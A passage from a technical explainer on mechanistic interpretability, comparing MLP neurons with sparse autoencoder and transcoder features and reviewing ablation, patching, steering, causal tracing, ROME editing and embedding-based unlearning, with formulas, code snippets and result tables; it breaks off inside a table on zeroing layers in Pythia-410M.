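Even when one MLP layer writes most of a concept, its output is a vector to which thousands of neurons contributed. Researchers can split that vector into the contributions of the model's own neurons, or into features learned by a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. From 2023 onward, most researchers chose learned features because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2026, several teams reported results strong enough to make neurons a serious option again, although researchers still disagree about how interpretable neurons are.

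### Splitting a write into neurons

Because a write is the sum $\sum_i a_i w_i$, a layer's share of the difference between two sets of texts splits into neurons without any approximation:

$$\text{share}_b = \sum_i \frac{\Delta a_i\,(w_i \cdot v)}{v \cdot v}$$

Here $\Delta a_i$ is neuron $i$'s average activation on the first set minus its average on the second. If `acts_a` and `acts_b` hold the token-averaged activations of one layer (texts × neurons), and `W_out` holds one output vector per row, the calculation takes one line:

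```python
neuron_share = (acts_a.mean(0) - acts_b.mean(0)) * (W_out @ v) / (v @ v)
```

Neurons can cancel each other, so the most negative shares matter as well as the largest. In the earlier two-neuron example, neuron 1 contributed 3 and neuron 2 contributed −0.5, for a total of 2.5, so their shares were 120% and −20%.

This view of the layer goes back to Geva and colleagues, who described MLP layers as key-value memories in 2021. A neuron's input weights are the key, which matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value, which the neuron adds to the stream when the key matches. The description fits the formula well, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron corresponds to one concept. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) learned groups of neurons from recorded activations. They found that related concepts, such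 as weekdays, share a core set of neurons, while other neurons distinguish one day from another. A list of the top neurons for "Tuesday" would therefore include many that are also used for "Friday".

### Splitting a write into learned features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a vector into feature activations, and a decoder, which adds up one fixed direction per feature. For an MLP write $m$, a simple version is

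$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(m - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad m = b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k + \varepsilon$$

Training rewards the autoencoder for making the error $\varepsilon$ small while using only a few features at a time. There are usually many more features than stream dimensions, so each feature can be quite specific. Any remaining error is still part of the layer's output, and the model may depend on it.

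A transcoder also produces a sum of features, but its encoder reads the MLP layer's input, so it learns to imitate the layer. Its encoder weights show which inputs lead to each feature. An autoencoder trained on the layer's output describes only that output.

| Unit | Computed from | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The layer's own activations | Exactly the write (plus any bias) |
| Autoencoder on the MLP write | The write | Approximately the write |
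| Transcoder | The MLP layer's input | Approximately the write |
| Autoencoder on the residual stream | The accumulated stream | Approximately the stream |

The last row causes confusion. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists a "John" feature for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which activates on that name in lists of names. It comes from an autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on the residual stream after block 11. By that point the embedding, 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers have added to the stream. The autoencoder is trained only on their sum, so it can't show which of them supplied "John". The embedding is an obvious candidate, because the name is already in the text.

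Recorded writes can help show which layers switch a feature on. Before the ReLU, a feature's value is a dot product between the residual stream and an encoder direction, so it splits into contributions from the embedding and each layer. If one MLP layer contributes 4 of the 5 units that a feature needs to switch on, that layer is mostly responsible. This calculation requires a separate recording of each layer's write, which the feature's page alone doesn't provide.

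It also helps to check a feature's hook name before interpreting it. Neuronpedia has a feature for phrases about "returns" in a small Pythia model. The feature's hook is `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, so it describes what the MLP layer in block 0 wrote. The word "neuron" is an unreliable guide, since the site's automated description of the "John" feature calls it a neuron.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

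The best-known problem is polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to things that seem unrelated. In InceptionV1, an image model, one neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a one-layer language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation was superposition, in which each concept is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

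Attempts to describe neurons also went badly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on the study's rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, also in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

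Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give two further reasons why the field moved away from studying neurons: representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Earlier researchers also found that the explanation of a neuron could change with the dataset.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (July 2026) still gives the textbook position that most neurons in modern transformers are polysemantic. It adds that a layer can contain both polysemantic and monosemantic neurons, perhaps because the network gives the most important or frequent concepts their own neurons and compresses the others.

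Some of the older evidence reflected the limits of the tools as much as the properties of neurons. The research lab Transluce later released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that these descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. For each neuron, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and the team kept the one that best enabled a second model to predict the neuron's activations.

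### Circuits made of neurons

A later Transluce paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", or handle a harder case like "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find the important neurons or features and 40 held-out pairs to test them.

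A circuit here is a small set of units that should be enough for the task. To test one, the researchers replaced every other unit of the same kind with its average activation and measured $m$, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{only the circuit}) - m(\text{no units})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{no units})}$$

If the difference is 5 for the full model, 1 for the model with every unit averaged and 4.6 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. In a reverse test, only the circuit's units were averaged, which should destroy the model's ability to do the task.

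Neurons did badly in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP output as the neurons, although those coordinates have no special meaning. When Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

The rest of the improvement came from a better way to choose neurons, called RelP. It multiplies a neuron's activation (or its change between the two sentences of a pair) by the gradient of $m$ in a simplified model, which treats attention patterns, normalization scales and part of the activation function as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever the MLP multiplies two numbers. Without this, the factors 2 and 3 would each get credit for their full product, 6, for a total of 12. RelP needs one backward pass, while the standard method took ten in this study and gave worse results.

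With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and the paper describes a circuit of around 100 neurons as enough to control the behaviour. Neurons were about as sparse a basis as the autoencoder features. The researchers found similar results in two Gemma 2 models.

Agreement is a simple task, though, and the attention layers kept running normally while the researchers replaced MLP neurons' activations with their averages. The connections between neurons were also less compact than the neurons themselves, since it took about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

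A second test used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, the method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. The hand selection makes a diagram of these groups look tidier than the computation, but the interventions suggest that the groups do roughly what their descriptions say.

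### Many transcoder features are copies of neurons

If neurons are this useful, what do transcoders add? *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the weights of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the layers they imitate.

To do this they had to give each gated neuron a single input direction. When the gate is strongly open, Swish hardly changes the gate product, and the activation is approximately

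$$a_i \approx (g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h) = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\big((g_i + u_i)\cdot h\big)^2 - \big((g_i - u_i)\cdot h\big)^2\Big]$$

A large positive activation means that the input matches $g_i + u_i$, and a large negative activation means that it matches $g_i - u_i$. The researchers therefore counted each neuron as two features, one that adds $w_i$ and one that subtracts it. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles.

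Many transcoder features closely matched a single neuron on both the input and output sides, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. These "neuron features" were a minority of all features but fired more often. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 57.9% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 82.8% in the largest. Early layers usually had far fewer of them.

The features that matched neurons were also much more likely to reappear in a second training run. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, 8,100 matched a neuron, and 7,600 of those (94%) reappeared when the researchers retrained it from a different random start. Only about 9% of the other features reappeared. The unmatched features also stayed closer to their random starting weights. These results are a serious problem for treating each feature as a real part of the model.

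Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in each MLP layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Without correction, these neurons preserved the predictions poorly. After one linear correction was trained for the pruned output, the predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders. Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP write more accurately, so much of what transcoders capture about the write may matter little for predicting the next token.

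Transcoders are better than neurons for very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers checked the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature. The feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. The neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988 as classifiers, so a high probing score does not mean that a neuron represents the concept. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, neurons matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

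### How many neurons matter for one token?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For every token, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts that ran. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence came from extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This suggests that one can ignore most of the terms in the sum when dividing up a write.

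A reply two weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), showed how much the result depends on which neurons are counted. According to the reply, Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but left the shared expert, which runs for every token, untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

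The group then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs around 4,600 neurons per layer.

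The counts of 200 for subject-verb agreement and 286,000 measure different things. The 200 neurons in the agreement circuit only have to preserve the choice between two verb forms in short sentences of a known type, while the larger count covers what is needed to preserve predictions about everything in the text. A researcher who asks about one concept can reasonably hope for a short list of neurons. Explaining everything a layer wrote for one token takes much more work, and in this sense it gets harder as models grow.

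Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may look selective partly because of how tokens are divided among the experts. If an expert receives only similar tokens, its neurons will look specialized even if they would respond to many other tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai divided up the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

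### Do most neurons have one job?

Cammarata, of Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the famous examples of polysemanticity. During training, neurons start with a narrow job and expand to neighbouring ones, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

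According to the essay, the 90% figure is uncertain because it depends on how weak an activation one includes and what one considers a single thing. Tools can also make a neuron's functions look unrelated when they aren't. One neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

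A more basic difficulty is that almost any two topics have some connection, and a person who expects to find one probably will. The students who rated top tokens for Geva and colleagues found patterns even in the top tokens of random vectors. A fair test of the 90% figure would mix texts from different neurons and use judges who don't know which neuron each text came from. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the claim.

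Tigges and colleagues rely less on judgements of similarity. They trace which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, then group these patterns into "modes". Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the others. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The disagreement is sharpest over weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily one can tell texts that activate one unit from texts that activate another. For the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When they also included weaker activations, neurons did clearly worse. Claims that neurons are clean therefore apply mostly to strong activations. This may not matter much for reading what a layer writes if weak activations contribute little, but that is a risky assumption for a rare concept or a subtle behaviour.

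Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so it has more need for compression, and overlap in both places would create too much interference. Linsefors also doubts that error correction would be worthwhile, and notes that a Goodfire method for splitting up a model's parameters found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. On this view, a researcher can read separate neurons cleanly even though their output vectors are not at right angles.

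### What a neuron writes

Most arguments against treating neurons as the parts that carry concepts concern the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows program, instead study what neurons add to the residual stream. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens and test the readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

The main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron, but it has the same effect in both cases. The automated description from Choi and colleagues, which is based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it writes $-w$, and a researcher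 who looked up the top words for $w$ would miss "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for reading writes, where the output is what matters, but it doesn't show that neurons aren't polysemantic. For example, "John" refers to an apostle in one prompt and a piece of software in the other, and the neuron's write alone doesn't show which. The count also depends on the J-lens, which can only describe a vector using single tokens. If half of a neuron's output vector represented something with no one-word name, the neuron could seem to contribute fewer concepts than it does.

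Their traces of individual facts lead to a similar conclusion. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model recalls the fact through several paths. But the neurons on these paths generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

Removing one neuron often doesn't change the model's answer, even if that neuron writes part of it. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the score for "John", and the next best answer has a score of 3. Removing one neuron lowers the score for "John" to 4, which is still the highest, but removing two lowers it to 2 and the answer changes.

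Changing what kind of answer the model gives may well be easier than removing a particular fact, which could explain the apparent conflict with the Transluce result. There, changing one neuron made the model answer most questions about state capitals with the name of the state. That neuron represented the instruction to name a capital, which all 50 questions share.

### Fixed output vectors and turning directions

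Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. At first this seems to conflict with the evidence that concept directions turn with depth, typically by 29° per layer in Oskin's small models.

A concept direction turns because later layers add new vectors to the stream, some of which cancel part of the old direction. No layer rotates a vector that is already there. Suppose early neurons write "apology" along (2, 0) in stories about honesty, and later neurons write "truth" along (0, 2). The direction that separates honest from dishonest stories then turns 45°, from (2, 0) to (2, 2), although both output vectors keep their meanings. Broad concepts like honesty are likely to gain different components at different depths, so their directions can turn even if every neuron's output vector has a fixed meaning.

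This explanation doesn't fully account for Oskin's finding that a single rotation predicts most of the movement between layers. If later layers read the stream in a rotated coordinate system, they should misread an earlier layer's output vector, and moving a neuron to another layer should change its meaning.

Whether a direction keeps "roughly the same meaning" across layers depends on how that is measured. A turn of 29° corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.87. Ten such turns in unrelated directions would leave a similarity to the original of about 0.26, an angle of 75°. Two random vectors in a stream with 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.016, positive or negative. A lens that ranks words could therefore still put the same word near the top after ten layers, even though the direction would have mostly changed as measured by its angle.

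The two findings can probably both be true, but they come from different models and measurements. A direct test would take one concept in one model, split the change in its direction between two layers into the contributions of single neurons, and check whether the neurons that produce the new direction write different words from those that produced the old one. If both groups write the same words in different directions, that would be evidence against the fixed vocabulary.

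### Can neuron descriptions explain complex behaviour?

Goodfire's strongest evidence that its neuron descriptions are accurate is that a judge model could use them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. AI agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a wrong description.

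Tigges and colleagues also removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that their method could at best have undone, so the descriptions predict a good part of what the neuron does for the model, but far from all of it. The 95% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison was with random text. Text that activates a Colorado neuron is easier to distinguish from random text than from text that activates a Utah neuron.

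The choice of texts matters for all of these results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations where a model does something new or unexpected. The post suggests testing the methods on texts such as jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does, a standard that a neuron firing on "Colorado" in a text about Colorado doesn't meet.

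Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Anyone who splits an MLP layer's output into contributions from neurons or features can check for this by running the same procedure on a random network and seeing how convincing the results look.

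Even good descriptions of single neurons may not explain a model's behaviour. The Dallas question takes three words of reasoning (Dallas, Texas, Austin), yet the method found 257 important neurons for it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this is too many for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. The lists will presumably be much longer for longer reasoning, or for a behaviour like deception that has no single correct next word.

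## Does the model use the concept that was read?

Finding a concept in an MLP write shows that the information is there, but not that any later layer responds to it. Suppose a layer writes (0, 2.5, 0.5) and the concept direction is (0, 1, 0). A probe along that direction correctly reads the concept's strength as 2.5. If the only later neuron has input weights (0, 0, 1), it receives 0.5 whatever the concept's strength, so the concept doesn't affect the output, apart from a small effect through normalization.

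A probe can easily read a concept that the model isn't using. The residual stream carries a lot of information from the prompt's words, whether or not the next prediction depends on it, and a concept may only matter several tokens later. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the concept in its training texts, such as a formal style in true statements. To find out whether the model uses a concept, researchers have to change it inside the model and measure what happens to the output.

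### Ablation, patching and steering

The bluntest kind of ablation replaces an MLP layer's whole write with zeros. If the answer changes, the layer matters, but a write contains much more than one concept. A more specific test changes only the component along the concept direction $d$, a vector of length 1:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m - (m \cdot d - c)\,d$$

$c$ is the write's average strength along $d$ on ordinary texts. Replacing the strength with this average instead of zero is called mean ablation, and it matters when a layer writes nearly the same thing on every input. If the strength is 10.2 on texts with the concept and 9.8 on texts without it, setting it to zero changes it by about 25 times the difference between the two kinds of text.

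With a direction `d` and an average `c`, a hook can make this change while the model runs:

```python
def remove_concept(write, hook):
    strength = write @ d                       # batch x positions
    return write - (strength - c)[..., None] * d

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    "The capital of Germany is",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.8.mlp.hook_out", remove_concept)])
```

This tests one layer's contribution. Testing whether the model needs the concept at all requires removing it from the residual stream after every layer, because the embedding and other layers may also supply it.

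Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher could run the model on "The capital of Germany is" and "The capital of France is", then replace one MLP layer's write at "Germany" in the first run with the same layer's write at "France" from the second. If the answer shifts from "Berlin" towards "Paris", the write carries a difference between the two countries that later layers use. The copied vector comes from a normal run, so it is usually less disruptive than a vector of zeros.

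Patching only one direction can be misleading, though. Suppose the write is (1, 0) in one run and (−1, 0) in the other, and later layers read only the second coordinate. That coordinate is 0 in both runs, so the write can't explain a difference between their outputs. But patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), which changes the second coordinate and therefore the output. Méloux and colleagues include this kind of error in their review of interpretability illusions. Patching the whole write reveals the error here, because replacing (1, 0) with (−1, 0) doesn't change the output.

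Steering adds a multiple of the concept direction to the residual stream. It shows that later layers can respond to the direction, but not that they do so on ordinary text. If the concept's strength normally ranges from 0 to 4, a response at 20 is weak evidence about normal use. Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from any disturbance of that size.

| Test | If the output changes | If it doesn't |
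|---|---|---|
| Ablate the whole write | The model needs something in this write | The write is unnecessary here, or something replaces it |
| Ablate its concept component | The model needs what this layer writes along this direction | Other layers may still supply the concept |
| Patch the write from another input | Later layers use a difference that the write carries | The important difference may travel by another path |
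| Steer along the direction | Later layers can respond to it | They don't respond at this layer and strength |

The best measure of the output is the difference between the correct answer's logit and a competing answer's, because an intervention can halve that difference without changing the top token.

### Causal tracing and the search for facts

One of the best-known uses of patching is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to look for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. An example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method has three steps:

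1. Run the model normally and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the embeddings' usual standard deviation, so the model often gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but use a hook to restore one of the original activations. The increase in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that activation helps.

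Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

To test whether the MLP layers were needed, Meng and colleagues restored the stream again but held the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention instead produced no similar difference between lower and higher layers. This suggests that the middle MLP layers turn information about the subject into the fact, which higher layers can then use with little further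 MLP computation.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers write facts about a subject into the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP layer's output matrix so that the layer writes something different for that subject. In a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so getting a model to give a new answer is weak evidence about where it stored the old one.

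### Does the location show where to edit?

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, looking separately at each of 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J got right. They used ROME at nine layers and measured each edit's success as a share of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability. For example, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

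Tracing results barely predicted editing success. At layer 6, the default layer for editing GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing methods could still change them in layers 4–9.

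One weakness is that ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation between facts for tracing to predict. However, the result also held for paraphrased prompts, other editing methods, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. Hase and colleagues then made the task more like tracing, for example by erasing a fact, strengthening it, or training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation.

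They explain this by suggesting that an edit can override information the model gathers in other layers, and write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This remains a hypothesis, and they point out a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on what earlier ones supply, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

Causal tracing still gives useful evidence about which activations carry a fact. It also identified the subject's last token as a good place to edit, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. But its resolution is limited because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, five in most of this study. A peak at layer 6 could therefore come from any of layers 4 to 8.

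If editing works in layers that don't hold the fact, a successful edit can't confirm that the edited layer holds it, and the same is true of steering.

### Knowledge in the embeddings

Work on erasing knowledge has found another problem with looking only at MLP layers. Several methods change MLP weights to make a model forget a topic, but the knowledge often returns after a little fine-tuning. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that it returns partly because of information in the token embeddings, which these methods don't change.

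The EMBER method splits token embeddings into directions, each shared by a small group of tokens such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand". To erase a topic, it subtracts the directions related to that topic from the embeddings of the tokens that share them. The researchers tested EMBER on 18 topics, alone and together with existing methods. These included RMU, which pushes the model's internal states on the topic towards random vectors, and CRISP, which suppresses sparse autoencoder features related to the topic. After erasure, they fine-tuned each model on a few paragraphs about the topic and used four-choice questions, on which guessing gives 25%, to measure how much it had relearned.

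| Erasure method | Gemma-2-2B-it, after relearning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 47% | 47% |
| CRISP | 55% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 42% | 52% |

Before relearning, EMBER lowered Llama's accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%, even without any change to the MLP layers. Two controls on the same embeddings lowered it less: replacing them with the average embedding gave 69.6%, and adding random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edits gave 76.9%. The direction of the edit therefore mattered a lot.

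It is less clear whether the embeddings themselves stored the missing facts. In causal tracing, adding noise to a subject's embeddings also stops the model from recalling facts, even though every MLP weight is intact. EMBER could similarly prevent the model from identifying what a question is about. After one edit, Gemma could still answer a question about Prince Harry, but when asked for the main character in Harry Potter, it requested more context. Either explanation would fit that result. The relearning results don't settle the question, because fine-tuning may be slow both to repair damaged inputs and to restore missing facts.

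The improvement also didn't extend to every test. On open-ended questions, adding EMBER to CRISP weakened the erasure, raising Gemma's accuracy on the erased topics from 2.1% to 10.1%. But it preserved much more knowledge of related topics, where accuracy was 69.1% instead of 41.9%.

Removing a concept from the MLP layers doesn't remove what the embeddings supply, so a test of whether the model needs the concept should also remove it from the embeddings.

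### Features for the concept and for the next word

A model can also represent a concept without mentioning it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues with "The platform". A model might predict "removed" next, and explaining only why the model predicted that word would not show how it recognized the toxicity.

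Palit and colleagues' method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, uses transcoder features in place of the MLP layers. Researchers can trace such features forward to see which ones contributed to a particular number, normally the next token's logit. Palit and colleagues also used a probe's score, which is the dot product of the residual stream with a difference-of-means direction.

For each prompt, this gave one set of features behind the probe's score and another behind the next token. Many features were in only one set. The researchers removed the probe-only features, the output-only features or the shared features, using 50 prompts per concept. The table gives the average probe scores for Gemma-2-2B, with the share of prompts where the next token changed in brackets:

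| Concept | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without output-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, about 60% of the probe's score could be removed without changing the next token, which is clear evidence that a strong reading doesn't have to matter for the model's next word. The separation between what the probe reads and what the model uses was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by less than a third and changed the token on a quarter of the prompts, while the shared features accounted for most of the score.

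The results for Llama-3.2-1B were mixed. Removing the probe-only features for toxicity lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10 without changing any next tokens. For truthfulness, removing the 11 or so features barely changed the score, but the probe was only 55.2% accurate at the chosen layer, so it had hardly detected the concept and the result isn't evidence of separation. For sentiment, the score rose from −0.47 to 2.40, far past zero, although Palit and colleagues describe this as a rise towards zero.

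They conclude that models represent concepts and produce words through separate mechanisms. That seems too strong. The probe-only features are by definition the ones the tracing method left out of its explanation of the next token, so it's not very surprising that removing them rarely changes that token. The experiment mostly confirms that the tracing was accurate. The shared features are just as important. For toxicity, removing the 166 or so shared features lowered the score by 66 points, slightly more than removing the 190 or so probe-only features did.

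The experiment also lacks a control that removes random features. The output-only set for toxicity had about 347 features, and removing that many active features of any kind might often change the next token. Finally, the experiment measured only one token. Recognizing a toxic message could easily change a model's reply without changing the next word.

### When later layers erase a write

Suppose layer 10 writes a concept with strength 3, and layer 14 writes −2.5 along the same direction. Someone who reads only layer 10 would find a strong concept, although a strength of only 0.5 remains by the end. In an extreme case, Oskin's specially trained models, the MLP and attention contributions to the answer were in the thousands and nearly cancelled. The weights of some neurons also suggest that they cancel concepts in this way, because the neurons write against the direction they read.

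Recordings alone can't show whether layer 14 was responding to layer 10. To find out, one can remove the concept from layer 10's write and record layer 14 again:

| Layer 14 after the ablation | Final strength | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | 0 instead of 0.5 | Layer 14 was erasing layer 10's write |
| Still −2.5 | −2.5 instead of 0.5 | Layer 14 writes against the concept for some other reason |

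Repeating the ablation with random directions shows whether the erasure is specific to the concept. This control matters because the middle MLP layer that Scherbakov and colleagues tested damped random directions even more than concept directions. Much of the apparent concept erasure in that layer may therefore be general damping.

A concept may affect the model's answer even if a later layer erases it. For example, layer 12 could read the concept at full strength before layer 14 removes it. To check, a researcher can remove the concept from layer 12's input, but not from the residual stream itself, and see whether the answer changes.

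### When other layers compensate

An ablation can also have little effect because the model has another way to get the answer. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, both copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting either component to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still copies $X$. Only removing both shows that the model needs at least one of them.

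This is a problem for circuits as well. A circuit with only $A$ and a circuit with only $B$ both reproduce the output perfectly and are the same size, so we can't choose between them by faithfulness or size. We can show that $A$ matters by taking a run where $X$ is 0 and patching in $A$ from a run where $X$ is 1, which makes the output 1. This is easy here because we already know about both paths, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that finding interventions that separate the paths in a large network is still an open problem.

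In other cases, another component compensates for the missing write only after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues called this self-repair the hydra effect in a 2023 paper. Suppose a layer adds 2 to the correct answer's logit. If a researcher removes its write and a later layer then adds 1.5 more than before, the logit falls by only 0.5.

The control repeats the ablation while holding the later layers' outputs and the final normalization scale at their original values. The logit then falls by the full 2, and the difference of 1.5 measures the compensation. Meng and colleagues similarly froze the MLP layers during causal tracing. Both numbers are useful, since the layer contributed 2 to the logit on the original run, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5 when the later layers and the normalization scale can change in response.

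### When an ablation puts the model in an unusual state

An ablation can have a large effect even if the model didn't need the information it removed. Later layers learned to process the states that occur during training, and removing several whole writes can produce a state unlike any of them, which may make the model fail.

*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, an intervention study of the 24-layer model Pythia-410M, illustrates the difficulty. Its experiments set either all attention outputs or all MLP writes to zero from a chosen layer to the end. The table gives the rank of the model's original top token after each intervention, for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when":

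| Zeroed from layer | Rank without attention outputs | Rank without MLP writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
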